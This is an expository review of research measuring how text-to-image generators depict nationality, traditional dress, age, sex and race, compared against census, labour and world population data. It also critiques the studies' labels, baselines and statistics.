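For family snapshots, the researcher could add household data as a second baseline. The United Nations' *Household Size and Composition* (2022) covers 196 countries or areas and draws on 1,059 censuses, surveys and other sources. The UN Population Division has since published a methodology report for a 2026 edition. The distribution of household sizes would be more useful than the average because the researcher could compare it directly with the distribution of people counts in the images. In Rwanda, 26% of households had six or more members in 2015. If 60% of the generated Rwandan snapshots showed six or more people, the researcher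 could check real family photographs to see whether visiting relatives account for the difference.

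## Traditional clothing in everyday scenes

The people counts could be compared with official data on household size, but there is no such data on what people wear. We therefore can't tell whether a generator exaggerates by counting the long white robes in its pictures of Saudi men. Researchers have partly solved this problem by asking for pictures of people doing specific activities. A robe may be ordinary dress for drinking coffee in Riyadh, but hardly anyone jogs in one, so a picture of a jogger in a robe is stronger evidence of exaggeration.

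### Early studies of portraits

The first large counts came from prompts that asked only for a person. The technology news site Rest of World analysed 3,000 Midjourney images in *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes* (2023), with 100 for each combination of five prompts and six countries. Of the 100 images of "a Mexican person", 99 included a sombrero or a similar hat. Of the 100 images of "an Indian person", 92 included a turban or similar headwear, and nearly all the subjects were men who looked over 60. All 100 images of Americans included a US flag.

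The journalists had no statistics on how many people wear sombreros, but 99% is clearly too high. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. The journalists also noted that very few of the Nigerian images showed a headscarf resembling a hijab, although about half of Nigerians are Muslim. This comparison is rough, because not every Muslim woman wears a hijab and most of the images of a "person" showed men.

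Jha and colleagues covered many more nationalities, 135 in all, with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides counting known stereotypes in the images, they tested whether the generator drifts towards stereotypes when the prompt doesn't mention any. For each nationality, they generated images from a plain prompt ("a Mexican person"), from prompts that added a known stereotype, and from prompts that added an unrelated attribute, then compared the three sets using CLIP. The plain images were closer to the stereotyped set than to the unrelated set for 121 of the 135 nationalities, whereas we would expect about half without any drift. But the stereotypes included skin colour, body shape and poverty as well as garments such as the sombrero, so this result is not specifically about dress.

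A portrait prompt also gives the generator little information besides the nationality, so traditional dress might disappear when the prompt describes the person doing something.

### Five activities and 206 nationalities

*Analyzing How Text-to-Image Models Represent Nationalities in Everyday Tasks* (Alsudais, 2025) tested this by generating images of people from nearly every country doing the same activities. The first version covered two activities with DALL·E 3. A 2026 revision expanded this to five activities and added Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each generator made one image for every combination of 206 nationalities and five activities, so together they made 2,060 images. A typical prompt was "a candid photograph of a group of people from [country] jogging".

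Alsudais labelled the images by hand, counting an image as traditional if at least one person in it wore traditional dress. For the two sports, Alsudais also recorded whether anyone taking part wore clothes impractical for the activity, such as a robe or a formal suit. At a football match, spectators' clothes counted towards the first label but not the second.

| Activity | Traditional dress | Impractical clothes |
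|---|---|---|
| Cooking at home | 44.7% | not labelled |
| Drinking coffee | 42.5% | not labelled |
| Playing football | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| Jogging | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Working from home | 12.1% | not labelled |
| All | 28.4% | 15.9% |

The overall figure combines regions with very different rates. Traditional dress appeared in 70.4% of the images for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. In the first version of the study, it appeared in none of the images for North America.

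Alsudais checked these differences with a chi-square test, which compares the number of traditional images in each region with the number expected if region made no difference. The result, 386.1, is far too large to be chance, but it grows with the number of images and so does not measure how strong the association is. Cramér's V does, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the region completely determines the label). For a yes-or-no label and $n$ images, it is

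$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{386.1}{2060}}\approx 0.43$$

The chi-square test assumes that the images are independent, but the ten images for each country are not. If a generator associates Oman with robes, it will probably draw them for several activities. In the extreme case, all ten images for each country would have the same label, so the data would amount to only 206 observations and chi-square would fall to about 38.6. With seven regions, chance would produce a value above 22.5 only once in a thousand times, so even then the regional pattern would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

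The association with national income is weaker (V = 0.28). Low-income countries had the highest share of traditional dress, at 53.3%. But income and region overlap. Most low-income countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, while several of the countries best known for robes, such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar, are rich. Comparing richer and poorer countries within each region would show whether income matters independently of region.

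The newer generator, Gemini 3 Pro, was not clearly better than DALL·E 3. It drew traditional dress less often (25.7% of images compared with 31.1%), but the clothing it drew was more strongly associated with region (V of 0.50 compared with 0.37). It also drew impractical sports clothes more often (18.2% compared with 13.6%), although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

### Why impractical clothes are better evidence

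The 70.4% figure for the Middle East and North Africa could be close to the truth for some countries and activities, even though it sounds like a stereotype. Many men in the Gulf states wear a robe every day, and many Indian women cook in a sari. The real share is unknown, so researchers have to assume one. OASIS, a toolbox for measuring stereotypes, sets it at 50%.

Measuring impractical clothing avoids much of this problem, because we can conclude that the generators exaggerate as long as we are confident that few people play football in a formal robe, even without an exact figure. In the first version of the study, 52% of DALL·E 3's football images for the Middle East and North Africa showed players in impractical clothes. Even if one in five real park games there included such a player, the generator's rate would be more than twice the real one.

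The label still depends on what the labeller thinks people can play in. Cricketers in Pakistan often play street games in a shalwar kameez, a loose tunic and trousers, and some women run in long, loose clothes and a headscarf. A labeller used to shorts and a jersey might call both impractical. A few residents of each country could check the doubtful cases, which would be much easier than surveying what a whole population wears.

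The "impractical" label also covers mistakes unrelated to national stereotypes, such as a footballer in a business suit. But suits alone would explain why the impractical images cluster by region (V = 0.38) only if the generators drew suits far more often for some regions than for others.

Images that show people in clothes from the wrong century can also be judged inaccurate without population data. For example, one of DALL·E 3's images of Italians showed them in ancient Roman dress.

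The best available substitute for a census of everyday traditional dress would be photographs or videos of people doing the same activity in each country. Alsudais suggests ActivityNet, a collection of videos organised by activity, but a researcher would still have to establish where each video was filmed and whether enough came from countries such as Yemen or Nepal. Family photographs would be less suitable because people dress up for them.

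### Limits of the labels

Any such comparison would have to count people, not images. Alsudais's label is positive if a single person wears traditional dress, so a picture of a crowd has more chances to qualify than a picture of one person. Suppose each person in a group of eight has a 5% chance of wearing traditional dress, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^8\approx 34\%$$

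A generator could therefore produce images with traditional clothing a third of the time while dressing only one person in twenty that way. People in the same picture probably dress alike, which makes the gap smaller. But the effect still complicates the comparison between activities, because the cooking prompt asked for a couple, and the football and jogging prompts asked for groups. The figure for working from home may also be low because many of those images were cropped to the upper body, leaving some traditional clothing out of view.

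Alsudais also counted the dress of a neighbouring country as traditional, so an image of Libyans in Emirati robes gets that label even though the clothes are wrong. This makes sense for a study of whether generators fall back on regional costume, because nobody has an official list of national dress for 206 nationalities. But the label can't separate accurate traditional dress from a regional mixture. That distinction matters to residents, who repeatedly named inappropriate clothing among the least realistic details in *Back to the Communities*.

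Jeans are distinctly associated with the United States, but few people would call them traditional dress. A result of zero for North America therefore partly reflects how traditional dress is defined. The definition has less effect on a comparison between, say, the Middle East and South Asia.

The study has only one image per country, activity and generator, so it provides little information about individual countries. If five of a country's ten images show traditional dress, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. To check this, Alsudais reran one country's football prompt five times in each generator, and nine of the ten images again showed clothes that were both traditional and impractical. But this country's images had received both labels in the original set, so the rerun shows only that one strong result was not a fluke. It doesn't show how often a prompt whose first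 image was labelled "no" would produce a "yes" when rerun.

In an earlier collection from the first version, the overall rates of traditional dress were fairly stable, even if individual countries changed from one run to the next. Alsudais gave DALL·E 3 the cooking and football prompts for 114 countries in June 2024 and again in February 2025. Traditional dress appeared in 57% and then 51% of the cooking images, and in 28% and then 23% of the football images.

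### When the activity changes but the picture does not

Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, approached the question without labelling individual items of clothing. They define exoticism as the exaggeration of certain features of a culture, often in ways that make the depiction less accurate. They argue that if a generator exoticises a country, the people it depicts from that country should look much the same whatever they are doing.

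One test used Stable Diffusion XL to generate images for each country from a plain prompt, such as "a person from Mexico", and from prompts that added an activity, such as cooking, hiking or working. CLIP then measured how similar the activity images were to the plain ones. A score near 1 means that adding the activity hardly changed the picture.

The average was 0.74 for 13 countries in the Global South (Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania) and 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia. Papua New Guinea had the highest score (0.88) and the United States the lowest (0.36). Even Colombia, the lowest of the 13 at 0.63, scored well above Britain and Australia, which both scored 0.42.

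In the generated images, Mexicans wore sombreros while playing football and working, Sudanese people wore white robes and turbans throughout, and Papua New Guineans were shirtless with face paint even on a flight. Americans and Britons wore aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf.

The similarity scores are based on the whole image, so a high score could also come from the same face, pose or village background. If a country's images are very uniform, as Ghosh and Caliskan found for Papua New Guinea, the score will be higher even if the clothes change. A low score doesn't prove accuracy either. If the plain prompt produced Americans wrapped in flags, as it did in Midjourney, and a cooking prompt produced them without flags, the score would be lower because the plain image was stereotyped.

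Ghosh and colleagues also generated images of each activity with no country named, but all the scores they report use the plain country images as the reference. Also comparing "a person from Sudan hiking" with "a person hiking" would show whether the generator had drawn the hike at all.

The choice of countries probably widened the gap. The researchers picked southern countries partly because earlier studies had found bias against them, and northern ones because generators were known to treat their people as close to the default person. Countries such as Japan, Poland or Chile might fall anywhere in between.

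It is also unclear how many images the study used. The main text describes eight activities and 25 images per prompt, and the version published at the AIES conference repeats the figure of 25. The appendix to the full version lists ten activities, adding flying and clubbing. It also lists three versions of each prompt ("person", "man" and "woman") and says that the researchers ran every prompt twice:

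$$16\text{ countries}\times 3\times 10\text{ activities}\times 2=960\text{ images}$$

The same list would have produced 12,000 images at 25 per prompt. If the smaller number is right, each combination of country and activity had only six images, or two if the scores used only the "person" prompts. The contrast between the two groups of countries is large enough to hold even with so few images, but single scores, such as Colombia's 0.46 for flying, may not be reliable.

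The full version of the study calls the Egyptian headgear a nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, while the conference version mostly calls it a turban. Some Egyptians wear turbans today, so images of airline passengers in turbans might be wrong only in how often they appear, while a nemes on a passenger would be plainly wrong.

Some of the study's best evidence comes from prompts that specified the clothing. Prompts for American people wearing caps produced baseball caps, but prompts for Indigenous Americans wearing caps still produced feathered headgear. This error can be identified from the prompt alone, without population data. Another pair of images shows two Indian surgeons, one described as Hindu and one as Muslim. The Hindu surgeon wears a surgical cap, while the Muslim surgeon wears a religious skullcap, which would be out of place in an operating theatre. The researchers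 chose these examples and do not report how often each mistake occurred.

### Automatic scores favour traditional dress

Alsudais found that a developer who tried to filter out such images by automatically discarding any with a low alignment score would probably remove the wrong ones.

Three systems scored how well each image matched its prompt: CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI language model that accepts images. GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to compare the objects, actions and attributes and then give a rating. All three gave higher average scores to images with traditional dress, although none of the prompts asked for it. For jogging, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings averaged 77.8 for images with traditional dress and 69.1 for the rest, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

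Alsudais then scored the same images against shorter prompts that either named the country or left it out. For football, these were "A group of people from [country] playing soccer in a public park" and "A group of people playing soccer in a public park". The table gives the difference in scores between images with and without each kind of clothing, in standard deviations (an effect size called Hedges' g). A positive number means images with the clothing scored higher.

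| Clothing | Scorer | Country named | Country removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | CLIP | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Traditional | ALIGN | 0.26 | −0.34 |
| Traditional | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| Impractical | CLIP | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| Impractical | ALIGN | 0.33 | −0.52 |
| Impractical | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.24 | −0.53 |

These differences are moderate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a value of 0.42 means a randomly chosen image with traditional dress scores higher than one without it about 62% of the time.

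When the prompt mentioned only the sport and not the country, the preference reversed for ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini, and both scored impractical clothes about half a standard deviation lower. Their scores therefore seem to reflect that a robe doesn't suit football, but the robe's match with the country's name outweighs this when the country is in the prompt. CLIP was less consistent. It still scored traditional dress higher without the country's name, and its slightly lower scores for impractical clothes could be due to chance.

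It makes some sense for the scorers to favour traditional clothing, because the prompt specifies people from a particular country and clothing is one of the few visible signs of where someone comes from. Running shorts don't show that a jogger is Jordanian. The problem arises when someone treats the score as a measure of realism. If a developer generates four images of Jordanian joggers and keeps the one with the highest score, the selection favours joggers in robes.

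The pattern could also come from the country names themselves, because most images with traditional dress depict different countries from those without it. If CLIP gives higher scores to prompts containing "Saudi Arabia" than to prompts containing "Belgium", whatever the people are wearing, images with traditional dress will score higher on average. Removing the names would then shrink the difference even if clothing had no effect on the scores. This would not easily explain why ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini scored images with traditional dress lower once the names were removed, but it could account for part of the advantage those images had when the names were included. A better test would generate many images for one country and one activity, then compare the scores of those with and without traditional dress.

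*Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of five generators and six countries, similarly found that when software edited the same image repeatedly, CLIPScore stayed level or rose while people's ratings of the image's cultural quality fell.

### The word "traditional" in rewritten prompts

Prompt revision may add the traditional clothes before the generator draws anything. Alsudais therefore also collected the rewritten prompts for DALL·E 3. When the original prompt asked only for a Saudi couple cooking at home, the rewritten one added "traditional Saudi Arabian attire", a traditional dish and geometric patterns on the kitchen fixtures.

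Half of the rewritten prompts behind images with traditional dress (50.3%) contained the word "traditional", compared with 16.6% of the rest. For impractical clothes, the figures were 23.2% and 4.7%. This looks like strong evidence that the rewriting puts people in costume, but the kind of activity accounts for some of the gap:

| Activity | Rewritten prompts with "traditional" |
|---|---|
| Cooking | 88.5% |
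| Drinking coffee | 31.5% |
| Jogging | 10.1% |
| Playing football | 4.3% |
| Working from home | 1.0% |

Cooking has by far the most rewritten prompts with the word and also the most images with traditional dress. Even if the word had no effect on dress within any activity, images with traditional dress would come disproportionately from cooking prompts, so their rewritten prompts would contain the word more often. In a rough calculation that spreads DALL·E 3's images with traditional dress over the five activities in the same proportions as those of both generators together, the mix of activities alone would produce figures of about 39% and 22%, a difference of about half the reported gap. Comparing prompts within each activity would remove the problem.

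Rewritten prompts containing the word "traditional" did not always produce images of traditional dress, and such dress also appeared without the word. In the first version of the study, 184 of 208 rewritten cooking prompts contained "traditional", but only 110 of the images showed traditional dress. In many cases the word may have described the food or the kitchen. For football, only 9 of 208 rewritten prompts contained the word, but 57 images showed traditional dress, so at least 48 of those images came from prompts without it.

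Wording other than "traditional" could be responsible for some of these images. One rewritten football prompt specified people "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", and the resulting image showed traditional, impractical clothing. A search for the word "traditional" would miss that instruction, as well as garment names such as "thobe", a long robe that Urman and colleagues found in rewritten prompts for Saudi Arabia. In their controlled test, rewriting caused more stereotyped images, but open generators also drew the dhoti, an Indian wrapped garment, from the original prompts.

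Comparisons between activities are somewhat uncertain because Alsudais collected the rewritten prompts for cooking and football in early 2025 and the others late that year, and OpenAI may have changed its rewriting in between. This does not affect the comparison between cooking and football, since both sets came from the same period. In those months, the system added "traditional" to cooking prompts about twenty times as often as to football prompts, but DALL·E 3 drew traditional dress only about twice as often for cooking as for football.

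## Generated people compared with census and labour data

Censuses record age and sex but rarely what people wear, and labour surveys record who does which job. Some countries also publish figures on race. Age and sex are easier to judge from a single portrait than population density or household size, so they should be among the easiest traits to compare with a real population. Researchers have made such comparisons since 2022, mostly with American data.

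### The first comparisons, 2022–23

Bianchi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They found that 99% of the software developers looked white, compared with 56% in American data. Their software classified every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as female. American cooks are more often white than American chefs, but the generator drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white, reversing the real difference rather than exaggerating it. Bianchi and colleagues think the images follow prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

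The study labelled race crudely, using CLIP to compare each generated face with averages of real faces whose owners identified as white, Black or Asian, then choosing the closest. Latino and Middle Eastern faces had to be given one of those three labels, which may have inflated the 99% figure.

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, compared images from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1 with American labour statistics for 43 occupations. Three paid annotators labelled each image. The share of women in the images was within five percentage points of the real share for only eight occupations with DALL·E 2 and seven with Stable Diffusion. But the correlation with the real shares was high (0.84 and 0.87), so the generators mostly showed more women in jobs that employ more women, but in the wrong proportions.

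With 50 images per occupation, five points is a strict limit. For a job in which half the workers are women, even an accurate generator would fall within it only about half the time. Eight out of 43 is still far fewer than an accurate generator would achieve. DALL·E 2 also drew no Black workers for 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion drew none for 37%. If 12% of the workers in a job are Black, 50 accurate images would include none only about once in 600 tries.

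Newer generators still have some of these problems. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), open generators drew 97–100% of programmers as men, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-image-1. Every generator drew only male construction workers. The GPT-image-1 figures are rough because they come from 20 images per occupation.

### A score for over-represented traits

These comparisons count any gap between images and reality, whether or not it matches a stereotype. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, proposed a score that counts only the over-representation of traits associated with a group. If $p$ is the share of generated images with the trait and $r$ is the real share, then

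$$\text{score}=\max(0,\;p-r)$$

The score cannot fall below zero, so it ignores under-representation. A generator that drew too few male doctors would score zero for "man".

The researchers generated 2,000 images for each nationality with each of three generators, from prompts such as "A photo of a Mexican person". They used ChatGPT to list stereotypical traits to look for. For each trait, they used CLIP to classify each image as closer to a description with the trait or to one without it.

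To estimate the share of Mexicans with a moustache, the researchers assumed that half of Mexican men have one. If 51% of Mexicans are men, the baseline is $0.5\times 0.51\approx 0.255$. FLUX.1 drew a moustache on 84.7% of the Mexicans it generated, so the score is about 0.59. The assumption is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if every Mexican man had a moustache, the baseline would be 0.51 and the score would still be 0.34.

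Clothing is a different matter. The researchers treated traditional clothing as a personal choice and set its real share at 50%. If 60% of the images show a garment, the score is then only 0.10. If 5% of people really wear it, the score should be 0.55. The table applies the same change to three of the published results:

| Trait | Generator | Share of images | Score with 50% baseline | Score with 5% baseline |
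|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sombrero, Mexicans | FLUX.1 | 58.6% | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Sombrero, Mexicans | Stable Diffusion 3 | 17.6% | 0 | 0.13 |
| Traditional clothes, Iranians | FLUX.1 | 56.1% | 0.06 | 0.51 |

With a 50% baseline, any garment that appears in fewer than half the images scores zero. Stable Diffusion 3 therefore passes the test even though more than one in six of the Mexicans it generated wore a sombrero.

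The scores are more reliable for traits that are certainly rare. The researchers say, without giving a source, that 0.2% of Iranians wear turbans. The generators drew turbans in 27% to 69% of the images. Even if the true share of Iranians who wear turbans were ten times as high, the scores would fall by less than two percentage points.

The age comparison is harder to interpret. The baseline for "old" Iranians is 40%, but far fewer Iranians than that are over 60, so "old" must include many middle-aged people. CLIP classified the generated people only as "old" or "young", possibly with a different age cutoff.

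### How OASIS calculates the share

The formula that Dehdashtian and colleagues give for the generated share would not work for large batches. It multiplies the classifier's probabilities $p_i$ that each image shows the trait:

$$P=\frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i+\prod_i(1-p_i)}$$

This is a reasonable way to combine evidence about a single fact, such as whether one man in several photographs has a beard. But the images in a batch show different people. Suppose the classifier gives 60 images a probability of 0.6 and 40 images a probability of 0.4. The average is 0.52, but the formula gives

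$$\frac{1}{1+(0.4/0.6)^{20}}\approx 0.9997$$

With 2,000 images, the result would almost always be very close to 0 or 1. The researchers also describe a version in which CLIP gives only yes-or-no labels. If a batch has at least one "yes" and one "no", both products are zero, so the formula is undefined.

The published shares include values such as 17.6% and 56.1%, so the researchers almost certainly counted the images labelled "yes" and divided by 2,000. The formula's problem therefore doesn't affect the published scores.

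### Iranians, Mexicans and Indians

Dehdashtian and colleagues published scores for five traits per nationality, which have these averages:

| Nationality | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Mexican | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Indian | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Iranians have high scores with every generator, partly because nearly all the images of them showed bearded men. But the averages aren't strictly comparable across nationalities, since each has its own list of traits. Six of the 15 traits, which involve clothing, hats or forehead marks, also use the assumed 50% baseline.

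The Indian scores are low partly because these generators rarely drew turbans (2.2% of images at most). Midjourney drew such headwear on most of its Indians in the Rest of World analysis, so the stereotype varies widely between generators. The scores also depend on which traits were listed. FLUX.1 drew only 32% of Indians as men, which gives "man" a score of zero. "Woman", which was not on the list, would have scored about 0.19.

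The researchers suggest that stereotypes are worse for nationalities with a smaller presence on the internet. India has 881 million internet users, Mexico 97 million and Iran 78 million, and the scores generally rise as the number of users falls. This is weak evidence, because three countries would line up in the predicted order by chance one time in six. Mexico and Iran also have similar numbers of users but very different scores with Stable Diffusion 3, and with FLUX.1 Mexico's average is slightly higher than Iran's. The number of users is also only a rough guide to the number of captioned photographs.

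A generator could draw the same man and the same woman over and over and still get a low stereotype score, as long as the share of men was right. Dehdashtian and colleagues therefore also measured variety along each trait. Stable Diffusion 3 tended to have less variety, even where its stereotype scores were low.

Naming a nationality in the prompt also changed the gender balance within a job. Stable Diffusion 3 drew 78% of doctors as men when the prompt named no country, 98% when it specified Indian doctors and 100% when it specified Iranian doctors. The researchers do not give the actual share of doctors in India or Iran who are men for comparison.

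### Comparing whole distributions

Total variation distance compares all the groups at once and counts gaps in both directions. If $P(x)$ is the share of images showing group $x$ and $Q(x)$ is its share of the population, the distance is

$$\text{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Here is an invented city with two generators:

| Group | Population | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
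| A | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 10% |

For generator 1, the gaps are 30, 25 and 5 percentage points. Half their sum, written as a proportion, gives a distance of 0.30, so 30 of every 100 images would have to show someone from a different group to match the city. Generator 2 has the same distance but the opposite error, so the distance is of little use without the individual shares. Because of random variation, even a perfectly accurate generator would typically have a distance of about 0.05 for 100 images of this city.

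Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used this measure to compare three generators with US census data. Their prompts named 50 American places, 50 occupations and 50 surnames, with 100 images for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each person as white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other. These are the average distances:

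| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

Even for the two closest generators, nearly a third of the images would have to change to match the population data. Flux did worst on occupations, Imagen on places and Stable Diffusion on surnames. (The paper's text lists places as worst for both Flux and Imagen, but its figures show occupations for Flux.) For Flux and Imagen, the differences between types of prompt are so small that a different set of 50 prompts could reverse them, but the difference for Stable Diffusion on surnames is too large to be reversed this way.

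All three generators drew too few Black people, and Imagen drew the fewest. Only 172 of its 15,000 images showed someone classified as Black, although the researchers had deliberately included places, jobs and surnames with large Black populations. Imagen drew far too many white people for Baltimore, where most residents are Black. The generators did better with surnames that point clearly to one national origin. For "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", the distance was below 0.1 for all three generators.

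Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones. It also generated a much higher share of Asian people than the United States has, which would be a smaller error if compared with the world population. Some prompts named American places, but many others gave no country, such as "A person who works as a nurse", so an American baseline is only one reasonable choice for those.

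### Compared with the world population

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, used the world population for comparison instead. They asked four Western and four Chinese generators for a portrait of a person, without naming a country, and collected 1,000 faces from each. FairFace software estimated each face's age, sex and race.

In six of the eight generators, more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39. About 30% of the world's population is that age. A request for "a person" may reasonably produce an adult, but people aged 20–39 are still less than half of those over 20. The table gives some of the other results:

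| | Under 40 | Female | Black | Young, female and Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 62.7% | 49.7% | 16.9% | 5.3% |
| FLUX Schnell | 78.5% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| Proteus | 91.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 97.4% | 17.2% | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| SANA | 100% | 95.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hunyuan | 94.9% | 82.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.1% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 1.7% |
| Kolors | 93.0% | 46.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
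| Wan2.1 | 98.1% | 47.2% | 20.0% | 6.4% |

The average across the generators is 42% female, but one generator draws almost only men and another almost only women. The last column shows a gap that can be missed when the figures are read separately. Few of Qwen-Image's faces were young Black women, even though most were young and the share of Black people was above the world average.

Wei and colleagues estimated the 5.3% in that column by multiplying the three world shares, which assumes that age, sex and race are independent. The population of sub-Saharan Africa is much younger than the world's, so the real share is probably higher and the shortfall larger.

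The race baseline is also rough because no official count of the world's population by race exists. The researchers assigned most countries to a single group and used national census figures for mixed countries such as the United States and Canada. They put all of Latin America in "others", although FairFace would label many Brazilians as white or Black. The baseline's 11% white share may therefore be too low, but that can't explain why more than 80% of the faces from each of three generators were white.

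Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison with regional figures. Western generators looked less skewed towards white faces when compared with the populations of the United States and Europe. Most of the Chinese generators produced too few Asian faces for China, where about 91% of people are Han Chinese. Hunyuan was the exception, with about 90% Asian faces. Prompting in Chinese did not correct the shortage, and three of the Chinese generators produced more white faces when prompted in Chinese. Young adults were still overrepresented whichever population the researchers used.

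Newer commercial systems can have similar defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with prompts that gave no race or nationality. Software classified more than 96% of the 3,200 generated people as white, and the people Gemini generated had an average age of 26.5.

Generated people appear older when a prompt names Iran. In the OASIS study, CLIP labelled 87% of the Iranians generated by Stable Diffusion 3 and 67% of those generated by FLUX.1 as old, while related versions of both generators drew mostly people under 40 when no country was named. The studies used different software to judge age, so the size of the change is uncertain, but its direction fits the Rest of World analysis, in which most of the Indians generated by Midjourney looked over 60. A generator may therefore overrepresent older people when a prompt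 names a particular country, even if it underrepresents them relative to the world population when no country is named.

### Few comparisons between countries

Of these studies, only OASIS compares images of several nationalities with a separate baseline for each, and it covers three. Bianchi and colleagues, Naik and Nushi, and Mucher and colleagues used only American data. Wei and colleagues used world and regional figures, but their prompts did not name a country, so they measured the generators' default output.

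A wider comparison of age and sex would be fairly easy, because the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*, where Wei and colleagues got their figures, also has tables for individual countries. A researcher could generate "a person from Japan" and "a person from Niger" and compare the adults in each batch with that country's adult population. The median age is about 50 in Japan and about 15 in Niger, so an accurate generator should draw noticeably older adults for Japan.

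### Errors in the labels

All of these results depend on labels for people who don't exist, so the labels can describe only how a face looks. Mistakes matter most for small groups. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the faces from a group but also wrongly assigns 5% of other faces to it. If the group really makes up 5% of the images, its measured share will be

$$0.05\times 0.95+0.95\times 0.05=9.5\%$$

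The classifier nearly doubles the group's measured share, which could hide that a generator under-represents the group. The same error rates would turn a true share of 80% into 77%, so they hardly affect a finding that most faces are white or young.

Race classifiers do well on a short list of groups. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that FairFace and CLIP classified generated faces correctly 95–96% of the time, and DeepFace 88%. But that study used only four groups and dropped the Middle Eastern and Latino categories because classifiers confuse them with others. Wei and colleagues merged both with Indian faces for the same reason, and their 19 human raters often confused the three groups too. This seriously limits country comparisons, because a study of Iran, Mexico or India would need these labels.

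In the American study, agreement on which people looked Hispanic was only moderate. Gemini often labelled faces "Hispanic" when the human reviewers considered them white. Imagen appeared to over-represent Hispanic people in its images of American places, but part of that excess may come from Gemini's labelling.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, argue that researchers shouldn't read race from images, because race is a social category that appearance does not reliably reveal. They measure skin tone instead. This avoids guessing at identity, but statistical offices usually publish data on race or ethnicity, not skin tone, so there is usually no official figure to compare the measurements with. Lighting and shadows can also affect the measurements.

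*Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (Novikov, Vranka and colleagues, 2025) tested three generators with prompts that gave an exact age and one of 212 nationalities. Estimates from two age-estimation models differed from the requested age by 3 to 5 years on average. For one generator, the estimates were about 2 years below the requested age for African faces and 2.6 years below it for Asian faces. The test can't show whether the generator drew these people too young or the models underestimated their ages. Errors of this size could put a face on the wrong side of 40, but they can't explain why more than 80% of a generator's faces look between 20 and 39.

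Dehdashtian and colleagues checked CLIP on photographs of celebrities, and it was right 96% of the time for hats, 95% for moustaches and 83% for beards. They report no accuracy test for turbans, sombreros or traditional clothes, which account for several of their main results.

### What should the images match?

Researchers also disagree about what the target should be. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field, found that some studies aim for real-world shares and others for equal shares. The same result can therefore count as a success under one target and a failure under the other. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, GPT-image-1 drew 35% of nurses as men, which is fairly close to an equal split, but only about one in eight American nurses is a man.

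The best argument for matching images to the census is that people use pictures to judge what is normal. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. Accurate images would keep those beliefs accurate, and no company would have to decide what society ought to look like. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, show that balanced images can be inaccurate. Adobe Firefly's images of monks included almost as many women as men, and only 5 of 52 people were Asian. DALL·E 3 split its pictures of January almost evenly between summer and winter, although more than 85% of people live in the Northern Hemisphere.

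Critics reply that real shares can be the result of past exclusion, and that repeating them may help preserve it. For this reason, Mucher and colleagues do not recommend the census as a goal. They point out that only 5% of American lawyers are Black, and they imagine a schoolgirl who asks for a lawyer six times and gets a white man every time. A generator that matched the statistics might not help her much, because the chance of seeing no Black lawyer in six images would still be $0.95^6\approx 74\%$. A generator can therefore be accurate over thousands of images while most users who request only a few see no one from a small group.

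Equal shares would largely solve that problem. With four groups at 25% each, a set of six images would leave out a given group only 18% of the time. Researchers can also use equal shares for scenes that no census covers, because they require no population statistics. *EmergencyBias* (2026) compares images of emergencies from seven recent generators with an even spread of gender, age and skin tone. All seven deviated from it, and the average deviation was largest for gender.

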